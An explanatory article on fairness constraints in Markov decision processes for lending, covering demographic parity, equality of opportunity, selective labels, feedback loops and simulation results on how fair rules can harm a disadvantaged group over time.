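# Fairness constraints in Markov decision processes and the long-run effects of fair decision rules

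## What are a Markov decision process, a fairness criterion and a feedback loop?

Research on fairness in repeated decisions studies how groups of people fare when an institution keeps judging them by the same rule, as when a bank judges loan applicants or a school judges candidates for admission. Most work on algorithmic fairness checks a rule against only a single batch of decisions. But when a rule stays in use, earlier decisions affect later ones, because a borrower who repays a loan gains a better credit score and an applicant whom the bank refuses leaves no repayment record. The usual model for such situations is the Markov decision process (MDP), which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error.

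Suppose a town has one bank. Every January the same residents apply for a one-year loan. Each resident has a credit score and belongs to group A or group B. Group B, the disadvantaged group, starts with lower scores. The bank is the decision-maker, and all the figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The bank's problem as an MDP

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define an MDP by four objects, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r)$. For the bank they are these:

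- The **state** $s_t \in \mathcal{S}$ is what the bank knows about an applicant in year $t$: the score and the group.
- The **action** $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$ is to lend or to refuse.
- The **transition probability** $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that an applicant in state $s$ who receives decision $a$ comes back next year in state $s'$.
- The **reward** $r(s, a)$ is the bank's expected profit on the decision.

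"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so it makes no difference how an applicant reached a score of 600. A **policy** $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the bank takes action $a$ in state $s$. A simple cut-off score is a policy in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

Suppose a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and credit scores fall into two bands, high and low. High scorers repay with probability 0.9, so a loan to one of them is worth $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$ a year. Low scorers repay with probability 0.75, and the same calculation gives a loss of 0.25. For simplicity, we assume a low scorer who repays moves into the high band and stays there permanently. A low scorer who defaults never applies again.

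A bank that looks one year ahead refuses every low scorer. A more patient bank might accept the loss of 0.25 for a three-in-four chance of a customer who brings in 0.5 every year afterwards. Which is better depends on how the bank adds up the years, and there are two standard ways. Write $r_t$ for the profit of year $t$, that is, $r(s_t, a_t)$. The first way is the **discounted reward**:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\big|\, s_0 = s \,\big], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

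An applicant who starts in state $s$ is worth the expected sum of profits over all years, with the profit of year $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The number $\gamma$ is the **discount factor**. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit ten years away counts for about 0.35 of the same profit today. A high scorer is then worth $0.5 / (1 - 0.9) = 5$, and a first loan to a low scorer is worth $-0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.75 \times 5 = 3.125$, so the bank should lend. The loan breaks even at $\gamma = 0.4$, and a bank with a lower $\gamma$ refuses it. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes $\gamma$ as controlling how myopic or farsighted the objective is. A myopic policy optimises each round by itself, as if $\gamma$ were zero.

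The second way is the **average reward**, the profit per year in the long run:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{H \to \infty} \frac{1}{H}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{H-1} \,\big|\, s_0 = s \,\big].$$

The initial loss of 0.25 does not affect the long-run average, because it happens once and the limit spreads it over infinitely many years. Lending to a low scorer yields $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$ a year. *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment* (2021) favours this measure for a long-running service, arguing that it captures long-term profitability better. The drawback for fairness is that a finite stretch of bad years does not affect the average either. For this measure, Belomestny and colleagues assume that under every policy the process settles into one long-run distribution over states, wherever it began. The toy bank does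 not meet this condition because a defaulter never returns, so its average profit from a resident depends on that resident's starting band.

### One applicant or the whole town

So far the state has described one person, as it does in *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019). There, the state is a pair of numbers $(\alpha, \beta)$ that encodes the bank's belief about one applicant's probability of repaying. A repaid loan adds one to $\alpha$ and a default adds one to $\beta$. A refusal can also increase $\beta$, because the applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay.

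In other papers, the state describes a whole population. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, track the distribution of scores in each group. The bank picks a probability of selection for every score and group, and the year's repayments and defaults shift both distributions before the next round. The survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, describes both conventions. The state can be an attribute of one person, such as income level, with accepting or rejecting that person as the action, or it can be the distribution of individuals, with an entire decision model as the action. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, note that their diagram of the process can represent either a randomly sampled individual or a population.

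The two readings agree as long as applicants do not affect one another. If the bank lends to 1,000 low scorers, each with a 0.75 chance of moving up, then about 750 high scorers apply next January. The readings differ when the bank has a fixed sum to lend, because lending to one resident then means refusing another, and a state that describes only one person cannot represent this. The choice also affects what a "group rate" means. With a one-person state, it is an expectation over the possible histories of a random member of the group. With a population state, the bank can calculate it each year from the state and the rule in force.

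### Two fairness criteria, computed once

Write $D = 1$ if the bank accepts an applicant, $Y = 1$ if the applicant would repay, and $G$ for the group. **Demographic parity** requires equal acceptance rates:

$$\Pr(D = 1 \mid G = A) = \Pr(D = 1 \mid G = B).$$

**Equality of opportunity**, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal acceptance rates among the qualified, here the people who would repay:

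$$\Pr(D = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = A) = \Pr(D = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = B).$$

Each side of the second equation is a group's **true positive rate** (TPR), the share of its qualified members that the bank accepts. Suppose 100 residents of each group apply one January, and an all-knowing observer sorts them as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, refused | 20 | 10 |
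| Would default, accepted | 5 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 15 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 65/100 = 65% | 40/100 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 60/80 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |

The bank meets equality of opportunity but fails demographic parity. To reach parity at 65%, it would have to make 65 loans in group B, where only 40 people would repay, so at least 25 of those loans would default.

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity, both illustrated by the table. First, when the groups' repayment rates differ, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which would accept 80 people from A and 40 from B. Second, parity allows the bank to choose carefully in group A and fill 65 places in group B by lottery. The acceptance rates would match, but on average 26 of the people accepted from B would repay and 39 would not. They add that this can arise naturally when there is little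 training data about one group. Equality of opportunity allows the perfect predictor but rules out the lottery, because the lottery's TPR of 65% is lower than group A's 75%.

However, the criterion takes the column totals as given. Eighty people in A would repay and forty in B, and the criterion does not depend on why these totals differ. If the bank's past refusals are part of the reason, a rule can satisfy the criterion every January while helping to maintain the difference.

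A **static fairness criterion** applies to one round of decisions and treats the population as fixed. **Long-run fairness** (many papers say "long-term") covers many rounds and includes the effect of the decisions on later states. Papers define it in different ways. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, require $|\Delta_t| \le \omega$ in every year $t$, where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the groups and $\omega$ is a small tolerance. Lear and Zhang instead compare the total improvement in qualifications that members of each group can expect over the whole process. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes between fairness at the end of a process, at regular intervals and at any time.

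The choice among these matters in practice. In simulations that start from real credit-score distributions, *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) reports policies under which the two groups' chances of getting a loan, and of paying it back, are far apart for roughly the first 20 steps but end up close together. If a step is a year, many of the town's residents would spend half their working lives with unequal chances.

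### Decisions that shape their own evidence

No real bank has that table, because a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. This problem is called **selective labels** (in machine learning, a "label" is the outcome to be predicted). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court.

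The bank's records don't show whether the 35 applicants it refused in group A and the 60 it refused in group B would have repaid. The bank can still check demographic parity, which needs only the counts of acceptances. It cannot compute a true positive rate, because the denominators, 80 good borrowers in A and 40 in B, include people it refused. Based on the records alone, group B's rate could be anywhere from 33%, if all 60 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. Using only the accepted applicants doesn't solve the problem, because the rate is then 100% in both groups, 60 out of 60 good borrowers in A and 30 out of 30 in B. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that this calculation always shows equal opportunity, whatever the policy.

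A **feedback loop** exists when today's decisions change the people or the data on which tomorrow's decisions depend. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five kinds by the part of the process that the decision affects. Two matter most for the bank. In a "feature feedback loop", the decision changes a feature the bank uses for prediction, such as the credit score, which rises when an applicant repays a loan and falls after a default. In an "ML model feedback loop", the decision changes the data to which the bank refits its prediction model, because only accepted applicants supply new outcomes. This second loop would operate even if nobody's finances ever changed. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback can reduce a bias as well as perpetuate or reinforce it.

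Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated the worst case of the second loop. They trained an initial model on data that contained no good borrowers from a subgroup making up 15% of the population. The model rejected everyone in the subgroup, so the system collected no outcomes for them, and repeated retraining never corrected the mistake. The data that the system gathered also made the model look better than it was. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.811 on the gathered data but 0.660 on an unbiased sample of the population.

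The standard check in machine learning is to hold back part of the data as a test set and use it to measure accuracy and fairness. Srinivasan (2020), introducing Google's simulation software *ML-fairness-gym*, gives two reasons why this fails in a system with feedback, and they match the two loops. First, a random tenth of the bank's repayment records covers only people it accepted, so it includes nobody below the old cut-off, the people a more lenient rule would let in. Second, the test set contains last year's scores, which stay the same whichever rule the bank tries, although the residents' real scores would change. A larger test set would fix neither problem. Lenders have a partial remedy for the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", in which lenders fill in estimated outcomes for the applicants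 they refused. These estimates rely on what accepted applicants did, and they don't account for changes in the scores.

Two lines of research start from this difficulty. One keeps the static criteria and studies how they affect a changing population. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) does this for a single step, and D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated the effects over many rounds. The other line writes the fairness requirement into the MDP, typically as a constrained MDP, in which the bank seeks the most profitable policy that keeps the gap between the groups' long-run outcomes within set limits.

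## How can a fair lending rule harm the group it is meant to protect?

A default lowers the borrower's credit score. If a fairness criterion leads a bank to lend to many people who will probably default, it can therefore lower the average score of the group it is meant to protect. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues modeled one round of lending to find out when this happens.

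### Two break-even points

Let $q_G(x)$ be the share of group $G$ with credit score $x$. A person with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with the score and, in the basic model, is the same in both groups. The bank gains $u_+$ on a repaid loan and $u_-$ (a negative number) on a default. The borrower's score changes by $c_+$ or $c_-$ in the same two cases, and the score of a refused applicant stays where it was. The expected effects of one loan are then

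$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x)), \qquad \Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

In their main experiment Liu and colleagues set the bank's loss at four times its gain, the same ratio as for the town bank of the previous section, and the score changes at $+75$ and $-150$. With $u_+ = 1$ and $u_- = -4$, the two formulas become

$$u = 5\rho - 4, \qquad \Delta = 225\rho - 150.$$

The bank breaks even at $\rho = 4/5 = 0.80$ and the borrower at $\rho = 150/225 \approx 0.67$. Between these two points, a loan on average loses money for the bank but raises the borrower's score. Jabbari and Wang, who reuse the model, call people in this band "investment candidates". The town's low scorers, who repay with probability 0.75, are among them. A loan raises their scores by 18.75 points on average, but one in four of them defaults and drops 150 points.

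### The outcome curve

If the bank lends to people with score $x$ in group $G$ with probability $\pi_G(x)$, the group's mean score changes by

$$\Delta\mu_G = \sum_x q_G(x)\,\pi_G(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given acceptance rate, lending to the highest scorers first maximizes both the bank's profit and the group's mean score. They can therefore describe the policy within a group by its acceptance rate alone, and they call the plot of $\Delta\mu_G$, the change in the group's mean score, against that rate the outcome curve.

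The curve rises and then falls because each additional loan goes to someone with a lower score than the last. Its slope at any point is $\Delta(x)$ for the next borrower, which is positive while that borrower's chance of repaying is above 0.67 and negative once it is below. The curve therefore peaks where $\Delta(x)$ is zero.

To put numbers on it, suppose group B has 100 residents in four score bands. (These figures are again invented.)

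| Chance of repaying | Residents | Bank's profit per loan | Score change per loan | Change in B's mean score if the bank lends to this band and all above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | +0.50 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 0.75 | 20 | −0.25 | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 0.60 | 20 | −1.00 | −15 | +11.25 |
| 0.30 | 40 | −2.50 | −82.5 | −21.75 |

A bank that only wants profit stops after 20 loans. If it lowers its cut-off from 0.80 towards 0.67, it also lends to the second band, and group B does better. Below 0.67, every additional loan lowers the group's mean score. Because the better borrowers' gains offset the first losses, group B is still slightly better off at a 60% acceptance rate than under profit maximisation. Its mean score falls below its starting level only at an acceptance rate of about 74%.

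Liu and colleagues classify policies by the change they cause in a group's mean score, $\Delta\mu$. A policy can cause improvement ($\Delta\mu > 0$), stagnation ($\Delta\mu = 0$) or decline, or "active harm" ($\Delta\mu < 0$). It causes "relative harm" if the group ends up worse off than under profit maximisation, even if the group's mean score rises.

### What each rule can do

Profit maximisation cannot cause decline in this model if every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. This condition holds when the ratio of loss to gain is higher for the bank than for the borrower, and here the ratios are 4 and 2. Liu and colleagues justify the condition by noting that a bank loses the whole sum on a default but earns only interest on a repayment. It fails for a lender that can recover most of its money after a default. If the bank lost only as much on a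 default as it gained on a repayment, it would lend to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, including people whose scores would fall on average.

Either fairness criterion can produce any of the three outcomes. Suppose the town has 800 residents in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 640 residents repay with probability 0.90 and 160 with probability 0.60. Without a constraint, the bank lends to 80% of A and 20% of B.

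Under demographic parity, the bank has to choose one acceptance rate for both groups. It raises that rate as long as the next loans earn money overall, which is the case while

$$g_A\,u(x_A) + g_B\,u(x_B) > 0,$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the groups' shares of the population and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the scores of the next person in line in each. One additional percentage point means eight more loans in A, worth 4 in all while the good borrowers last, and one more in B. Even when that loan goes to someone who will repay with probability 0.30 and loses 2.50, the bank comes out ahead. It therefore goes on to 80% in both groups, and the mean score in B falls by 5.25 points. The bank accepts bad loans in the small group because cutting back in the large one would cost it more.

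If the groups are equal in size and everything else stays the same, each percentage point added to the shared acceptance rate adds one loan in each group, and the bank stops at 40%, the best possible rate for group B. The bank now turns away half of the group A borrowers it would otherwise have accepted. The theorems in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* follow the same pattern. Demographic parity does better than profit maximisation when the disadvantaged group's share of the population is in a middle range. It causes decline when that share is small enough and group A's unconstrained acceptance rate, applied to group B, would lower B's mean score.

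Equality of opportunity usually restrains the bank more. A loan to someone who will probably default adds little to a group's true positive rate (TPR), so raising the rate that way is expensive. In the town with 800 and 100 residents, raising group B's TPR by one point takes about 1.9 loans in the lowest band and loses the bank 4.75, while the matching point in group A earns it about 3.73. The loss is larger than the gain, so the bank stops before it reaches the lowest band.

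| Rule | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B | Change in B's mean score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 80% | 20% | +10.5 | 330 |
| Equality of opportunity | 74% | 60% | +11.25 | 280 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −5.25 | 255 |

Liu and colleagues compare equality of opportunity with demographic parity for two groups whose score distributions have the same shape, with group B's shifted lower. They assume that repayment rises linearly with the score and that lending to everyone above B's average score would raise that average. Under these assumptions, they prove that equality of opportunity raises B's average whenever demographic parity does, and in some cases where parity lowers it. But they also found settings where the ranking is reversed, so neither criterion is safer in general.

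Equality of opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, which demographic parity never does as long as the unconstrained bank accepts a smaller share of that group. For example, a bank might serve two groups of 100 people. Group A has 50 people who repay with probability 0.90 and 50 who repay with probability 0.70. Group B, the disadvantaged group, has 30 who repay with probability 0.95 and 70 who repay with probability 0.10. An unconstrained bank accepts 50% of A and 30% of B, but its true positive rate is 56% in A and 80% in B, because most of B's repayers are among the 30 it accepts. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these rates is to refuse about nine of B's 30 best borrowers. Liu and colleagues trace this result to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

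### The experiment on FICO scores

To see which of these cases is realistic, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared black borrowers, whom they set at 18% of the population, with white non-Hispanic borrowers at 82%. A person counted as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers estimated the chance of repayment at each score separately for the two groups.

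When the bank's loss on a default was four times its gain on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of the black group, while profit maximisation and equality of opportunity raised it by similar amounts. When the loss was ten times the gain, none of the three rules caused a decline. The bank then breaks even at a repayment probability of $10/11 \approx 0.91$, so it lends cautiously to both groups, which leaves a wider gap between its cut-off and the point where loans start to hurt borrowers.

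The score distributions and repayment rates in this experiment are real, but the loans are simulated and the score changes of $+75$ and $-150$ are assumptions. The repayment rates also measure how people handled existing debts, which may differ from how they would handle a new loan that a stricter bank would have refused.

Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, repeated the test with trained classifiers. They generated 100,000 applicants from the same FICO statistics, 12% of them black, and trained four standard kinds of model with and without each of five fairness constraints. With the same score changes, demographic parity again gave black applicants the worst result with every kind of model. But equality of opportunity also did worse than no constraint, and most of the constrained models lowered the black group's mean score.

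The results probably differ because the models optimise different things. Jorgensen and colleagues trained theirs for accuracy, and the most accurate classifier accepts anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Its cut-off is therefore near 0.50, which is already more lenient than the 0.67 at which the outcome curve peaks, so a constraint that raises acceptance in the disadvantaged group makes that group's outcome worse. If this explanation is right, the two studies agree about the curve, and the later one covers the case where the bank's own rule is already too lenient for the borrowers' good.

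*Not So Fair* also varies the group's share of the population and the size of the score changes. When black applicants made up 88% of the generated data, the gaps between the constrained and unconstrained models almost disappeared, as one would expect if a fairness constraint harms a group mainly when the group is small. When score gains and losses averaged 100 points each, only demographic parity still lowered the black group's mean score. When gains averaged 150 points and losses 75, demographic parity still ranked last. It therefore ranks last under quite different assumptions about score gains and losses, but whether the other constraints lower the group's mean score depends on those assumptions.

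### When the bank misjudges the scores

This analysis assumes that the bank estimates scores correctly. Liu and colleagues prove that if the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends too little to that group under both profit maximisation and demographic parity, and also under equality of opportunity if an additional condition holds. A criterion that increases lending can then increase it by more before it does harm.

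Suppose the bank mistakes half of group B's best borrowers for members of the second band. It then makes only 10 loans in B, and the group's mean score rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. Any acceptance rate between 10% and about 67% would now serve the group better than profit maximisation, compared with 20% to about 61% when scores are correct. This is an argument for fairness criteria where there is evidence that scores understate a group's ability to repay.

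The proof covers only underestimates, and overestimates have the opposite effect. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) simulated a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600 in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. When the bank's cut-off for the minority group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank now lent to people with raised scores who were unlikely to repay. Demographic parity was more sensitive to the change than equality of opportunity.

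### What if a refusal also hurts?

The assumption easiest to challenge is that a refusal leaves the applicant no worse off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a denied application can lower a credit score, but say that the effect is small compared with that of a default. Creager and colleagues object that going without the loan may create further financial trouble. For instance, a business may fail for lack of cash.

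The model can include a score penalty for being refused, and the result depends heavily on its size. Suppose every refused applicant loses 30 points, a fifth of the penalty for default. A loan then gives a higher expected score than a refusal to anyone whose chance of repaying is above $120/225 \approx 0.53$. In the town with 800 and 100 residents, profit maximisation refuses 80 members of group B, and the group's mean score falls by 13.5 points. Demographic parity refuses only 20, and the mean falls by 11.25. Equality of opportunity does best of the three, with a fall of 0.75. Demographic parity is worse for group B than profit maximisation when the refusal penalty is below about 26 points, and better when it is above that.

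For the argument to hold in this example, a default must hurt almost six times as much as a refusal. Liu and colleagues say that their results also hold in a model where refusals do harm, if the advantage of a loan over a refusal increases with the score and profit maximisation still does not lower the group's mean score. The second condition fails in this example. Finding out where it fails in real lending requires data, and credit scores are poorly suited to this because they don't reflect what borrowers did with the money.

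### One step ahead

The model also stops after one round. Liu and colleagues chose a single round because the designer of a system usually knows when someone will next evaluate it, and because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. But some of the conflict between bank and borrower comes from this short horizon, since the patient bank in the previous section lends to the town's low scorers without any fairness rule.

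Repeating the model is easy in principle, and D'Amour and colleagues later simulated lending over many rounds, but errors can build up. Creager and colleagues ran the equality-of-opportunity rule for several steps using repayment rates pooled across the two groups instead of each group's own. In one version the bank used the pooled rates only to set its cut-offs, and in the other those rates also determined who repaid. The bank's profit changed little in either version, but the groups' score changes were more sensitive to this error, especially in the second. A lender that checks such a model against its own profits could therefore miss an error that matters a good deal to its borrowers.

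### Aiming at the outcome directly

The bank can try to raise the disadvantaged group's scores without equalising any rate. Liu and colleagues propose that it maximise $\Delta\mu_B$ while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. The solution is again a cut-off score, which the bank lowers until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit. In the town this means lending to 40% of group B, which raises its mean score by 14.25 points and reduces the bank's profit from 330 to 325. Both fairness criteria cost the bank far more and do less for the group. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method for classifiers with a similar aim. The method keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair delayed impact below a tolerance set by the user.

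Designing such a policy requires knowing where the peak is. Liu and colleagues take the repayment probabilities as given, which Creager and colleagues call a very strong assumption. A profit-maximising bank has no repayment records for borrowers between 0.67 and 0.80 because they are all below its cut-off, which is an example of selective labels. Creager and colleagues used simulated records from such a bank to predict the profit from other cut-offs, and an ordinary regression made large errors at low cut-offs. A second method did better at every cut-off by also accounting for how likely the old policy was to make each decision. But this method works only if the old policy was slightly random, so that the bank sometimes lent to people it would normally refuse.

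## What did D'Amour and colleagues find when they simulated lending over many rounds?

In *Fairness is not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the one-step model to many rounds, so the bank's loans changed the credit scores it used in later rounds. They compared a bank that maximises profit with one that also equalises the two groups' true positive rates (TPRs). The second bank gave the disadvantaged group more loans, but the gap in credit scores ended up wider. Its TPRs were also unequal over the whole run, although it had equalised them at every step.

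### Why they used a simulation

Machine learning research usually works with fixed data sets, which D'Amour and colleagues see as a main reason why long-run effects are hard to study. A fixed data set cannot show how people would respond to a new lending rule. A trial on real borrowers could, but *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) argues that measuring long-term harm to a group this way would require somebody to apply rules that they expect to fail, which it calls ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulations.

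Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by proving theorems about a single round. Such theorems are harder to prove for many rounds, because each new cut-off depends on the current scores, which depend on random repayments under all the earlier cut-offs. Srinivasan notes that other fields already use simulation for systems of this kind, where exact formulas are hard to find. A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions about lending, but not whether real lending resembles them. *Environments*, the guide to the software's scenarios, calls them "stylized toy examples".

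### How ML-fairness-gym works

D'Amour and colleagues released their software, ML-fairness-gym, as open source. It builds on OpenAI's Gym, a widely used framework for reinforcement learning, and divides a simulation into an environment, an agent and one or more metrics. The environment is the simulated world, here the applicants and their credit scores. The agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it observes only part of the environment's state and chooses an action that changes the state.

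Metrics examine the history of the run and can use information that the agent lacks. According to ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a metric can look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and can simulate what a different action would have done at any point in the run. The researcher therefore avoids the problem of selective labels and can calculate each group's true positive rate (TPR) directly.

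The software has no built-in definition of fairness. Its developers recommend using several metrics at once, and they decided against a leaderboard because different notions of fairness are hard to compare. Besides lending, the 2020 paper simulates college admissions and the allocation of attention between sites.

### The lending loop

The lending environment follows the model of Liu and colleagues. It keeps track of the distribution of scores in each group, the current applicant's score and group, and the bank's cash. Scores are whole numbers from 1 up to a maximum, which Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, set at 7 for their own experiments. Each step deals with one application:

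1. The environment draws an applicant from one of the two groups, with a score from that group's current distribution.
2. The agent observes the score and the group, and accepts or refuses.
3. If the agent accepts, the applicant repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which depends only on the score $x$.
4. The bank's cash goes up after a repayment and down after a default. The agent's reward is the change in cash, so a refusal brings zero.
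5. A repayment raises the borrower's score and a default lowers it, which shifts the distribution for the whole group.
6. The agent sets its cut-offs again to suit the new distributions, and the next applicant arrives.

A step is therefore much shorter than a year in the town example. A run of 10,000 steps consists of 10,000 applications, many from people who have applied before.

The "max reward" agent accepts anyone whose loan has a positive expected profit. The equality-of-opportunity agent, or EO agent, chooses a cut-off $k_G$ for each group. In the notation of the previous section, with $q_{G,t}(x)$ for the share of group $G$ that has score $x$ at step $t$, it maximises

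$$\sum_{G} g_G \sum_{x \ge k_G} q_{G,t}(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TPR}_{A,t} = \mathrm{TPR}_{B,t},$$

where

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{G,t} = \frac{\sum_{x \ge k_G} q_{G,t}(x)\,\rho(x)}{\sum_{x} q_{G,t}(x)\,\rho(x)}.$$

The denominator is the share of group $G$ that would repay a loan at step $t$, and the numerator is the part of that share above the cut-off. Both agents are myopic because $u(x)$ covers only the present loan, and the formula omits that loan's effect on the next distribution, $q_{G,t+1}$.

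The agent needs to know the score distributions and the repayment probabilities to solve this problem. In the introductory demonstration that comes with *Fairness is not Static*, the bank has to learn from experience, so it lends to everyone for the first 200 steps and then uses the results to find the most accurate cut-off. But Yu and colleagues point out that D'Amour and colleagues gave the EO agent in the paper "oracle access", meaning that it could read the true distributions and the exact repayment probabilities. Its results therefore can't be due to poor data. They come from applying a static fairness criterion to a population that the bank's own loans keep changing.

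### More loans and a wider credit gap

In the simulations, the EO agent sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the max reward agent did, so more of the group's members got loans and more defaulted. Srinivasan reports that the group's credit scores fell by more than the other group's, and that the gap between the groups, measured by average probability of repayment, ended up wider than under the max reward agent. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans in total from the EO agent.

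Some bookkeeping shows how both can be true. If a repayment raises a score by one point and a default lowers it by one, then over a whole run

$$\text{loans} = \text{repayments} + \text{defaults}, \qquad \text{change in total score} = \text{repayments} - \text{defaults}.$$

This leaves aside borrowers already at the top or bottom of the scale. Every additional default adds to the first total and subtracts from the second. As an invented example, suppose the max reward agent makes 1,000 loans to group B, and the EO agent makes 800 more to people who repay with probability 0.25.

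| | Loans to group B | Repaid | Defaulted | Change in B's total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max reward agent | 1,000 | 650 | 350 | +300 |
| EO agent | 1,800 | 850 | 950 | −100 |

Srinivasan leaves open whether the EO agent is better for the disadvantaged group. It is better if we measure welfare by loans received and worse if we measure it by credit scores.

Neither measure seems adequate to me as an account of what borrowers gain, so

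 it helps to look at the 800 additional loans directly. They gave 200 people a loan they could repay and 600 people a debt they could not. If a successful loan is worth $b$ to the borrower and a default costs the borrower $h$, the additional lending does more good than harm only when $200b > 600h$, so a success has to be worth more than three times the cost of a default. For loans with repayment probability $p$, the condition is $b/h > (1-p)/p$. A count of loans ignores $h$ entirely. Credit scores count the damage to future borrowing, but leave out whatever the borrower did with the money.

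As in the one-step model, whether the constraint raises or lowers the group's scores depends on how much repayments and defaults change the bank's profit and borrowers' scores. In the introductory demonstration, the bank loses as much on a default as it earns on a repayment. If a default also lowers a borrower's score by as much as a repayment raises it, the max reward agent already lends up to the peak of the outcome curve, and any further loans to the disadvantaged group lower its average score.

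A later replication found the opposite. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, rebuilt the lending environment and ran it for 10,000 steps at a time. They measured the credit gap by the Kantorovich distance, which is the average number of points scores would have to move for one group's distribution to match the other's. The gap at the end was 2.71 under the EO agent and 3.08 under the profit-maximiser. In a second version, repayment also depended on a hidden trait, the applicant's conscientiousness, and the gap was again smaller under the EO agent, at 2.24 against 2.56.

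The reversal could be due to different stakes, or to the EO agent holding the advantaged group back. In the first version, the EO agent accepted 83% of that group's good borrowers, while the profit-maximiser accepted 92%, so fewer of them had the chance to raise their scores. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the disadvantaged group is better off, unless its own scores have risen. Together, the two studies show that equality of opportunity can widen or narrow the credit gap over a long run, much as Liu and colleagues found for one step.

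### Equal at every step, unequal over the run

The equal-opportunity agent equalises the groups' true positive rates at each step, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the rates over the whole run were still unequal. Srinivasan calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

Suppose a bank accepts half of the qualified applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. Group A has 100 qualified applicants each year. Group B has 100 in the first year but only 20 in the second.

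| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Group A, qualified and accepted | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Group A, TPR | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Group B, qualified | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Group B, qualified and accepted | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Group B, TPR | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The overall TPR is an average of the yearly rates, weighted by the number of qualified applicants in each year. Half of group A's qualified applicants applied in the generous year, but only a sixth of group B's did. When the yearly rates are equal between groups, the overall difference is

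$$\mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{TPR}_B = (w_A - w_B)\,(\mathrm{TPR}_2 - \mathrm{TPR}_1) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)(0.9 - 0.5) \approx 0.13,$$

where $w_G$ is the share of group $G$'s qualified applicants who applied in year two. The difference vanishes if the bank is equally generous in both years, or if the two groups' qualified applicants are spread over the years in the same way. With the generous year first, group B would come out ahead, at 0.83 against 0.70.

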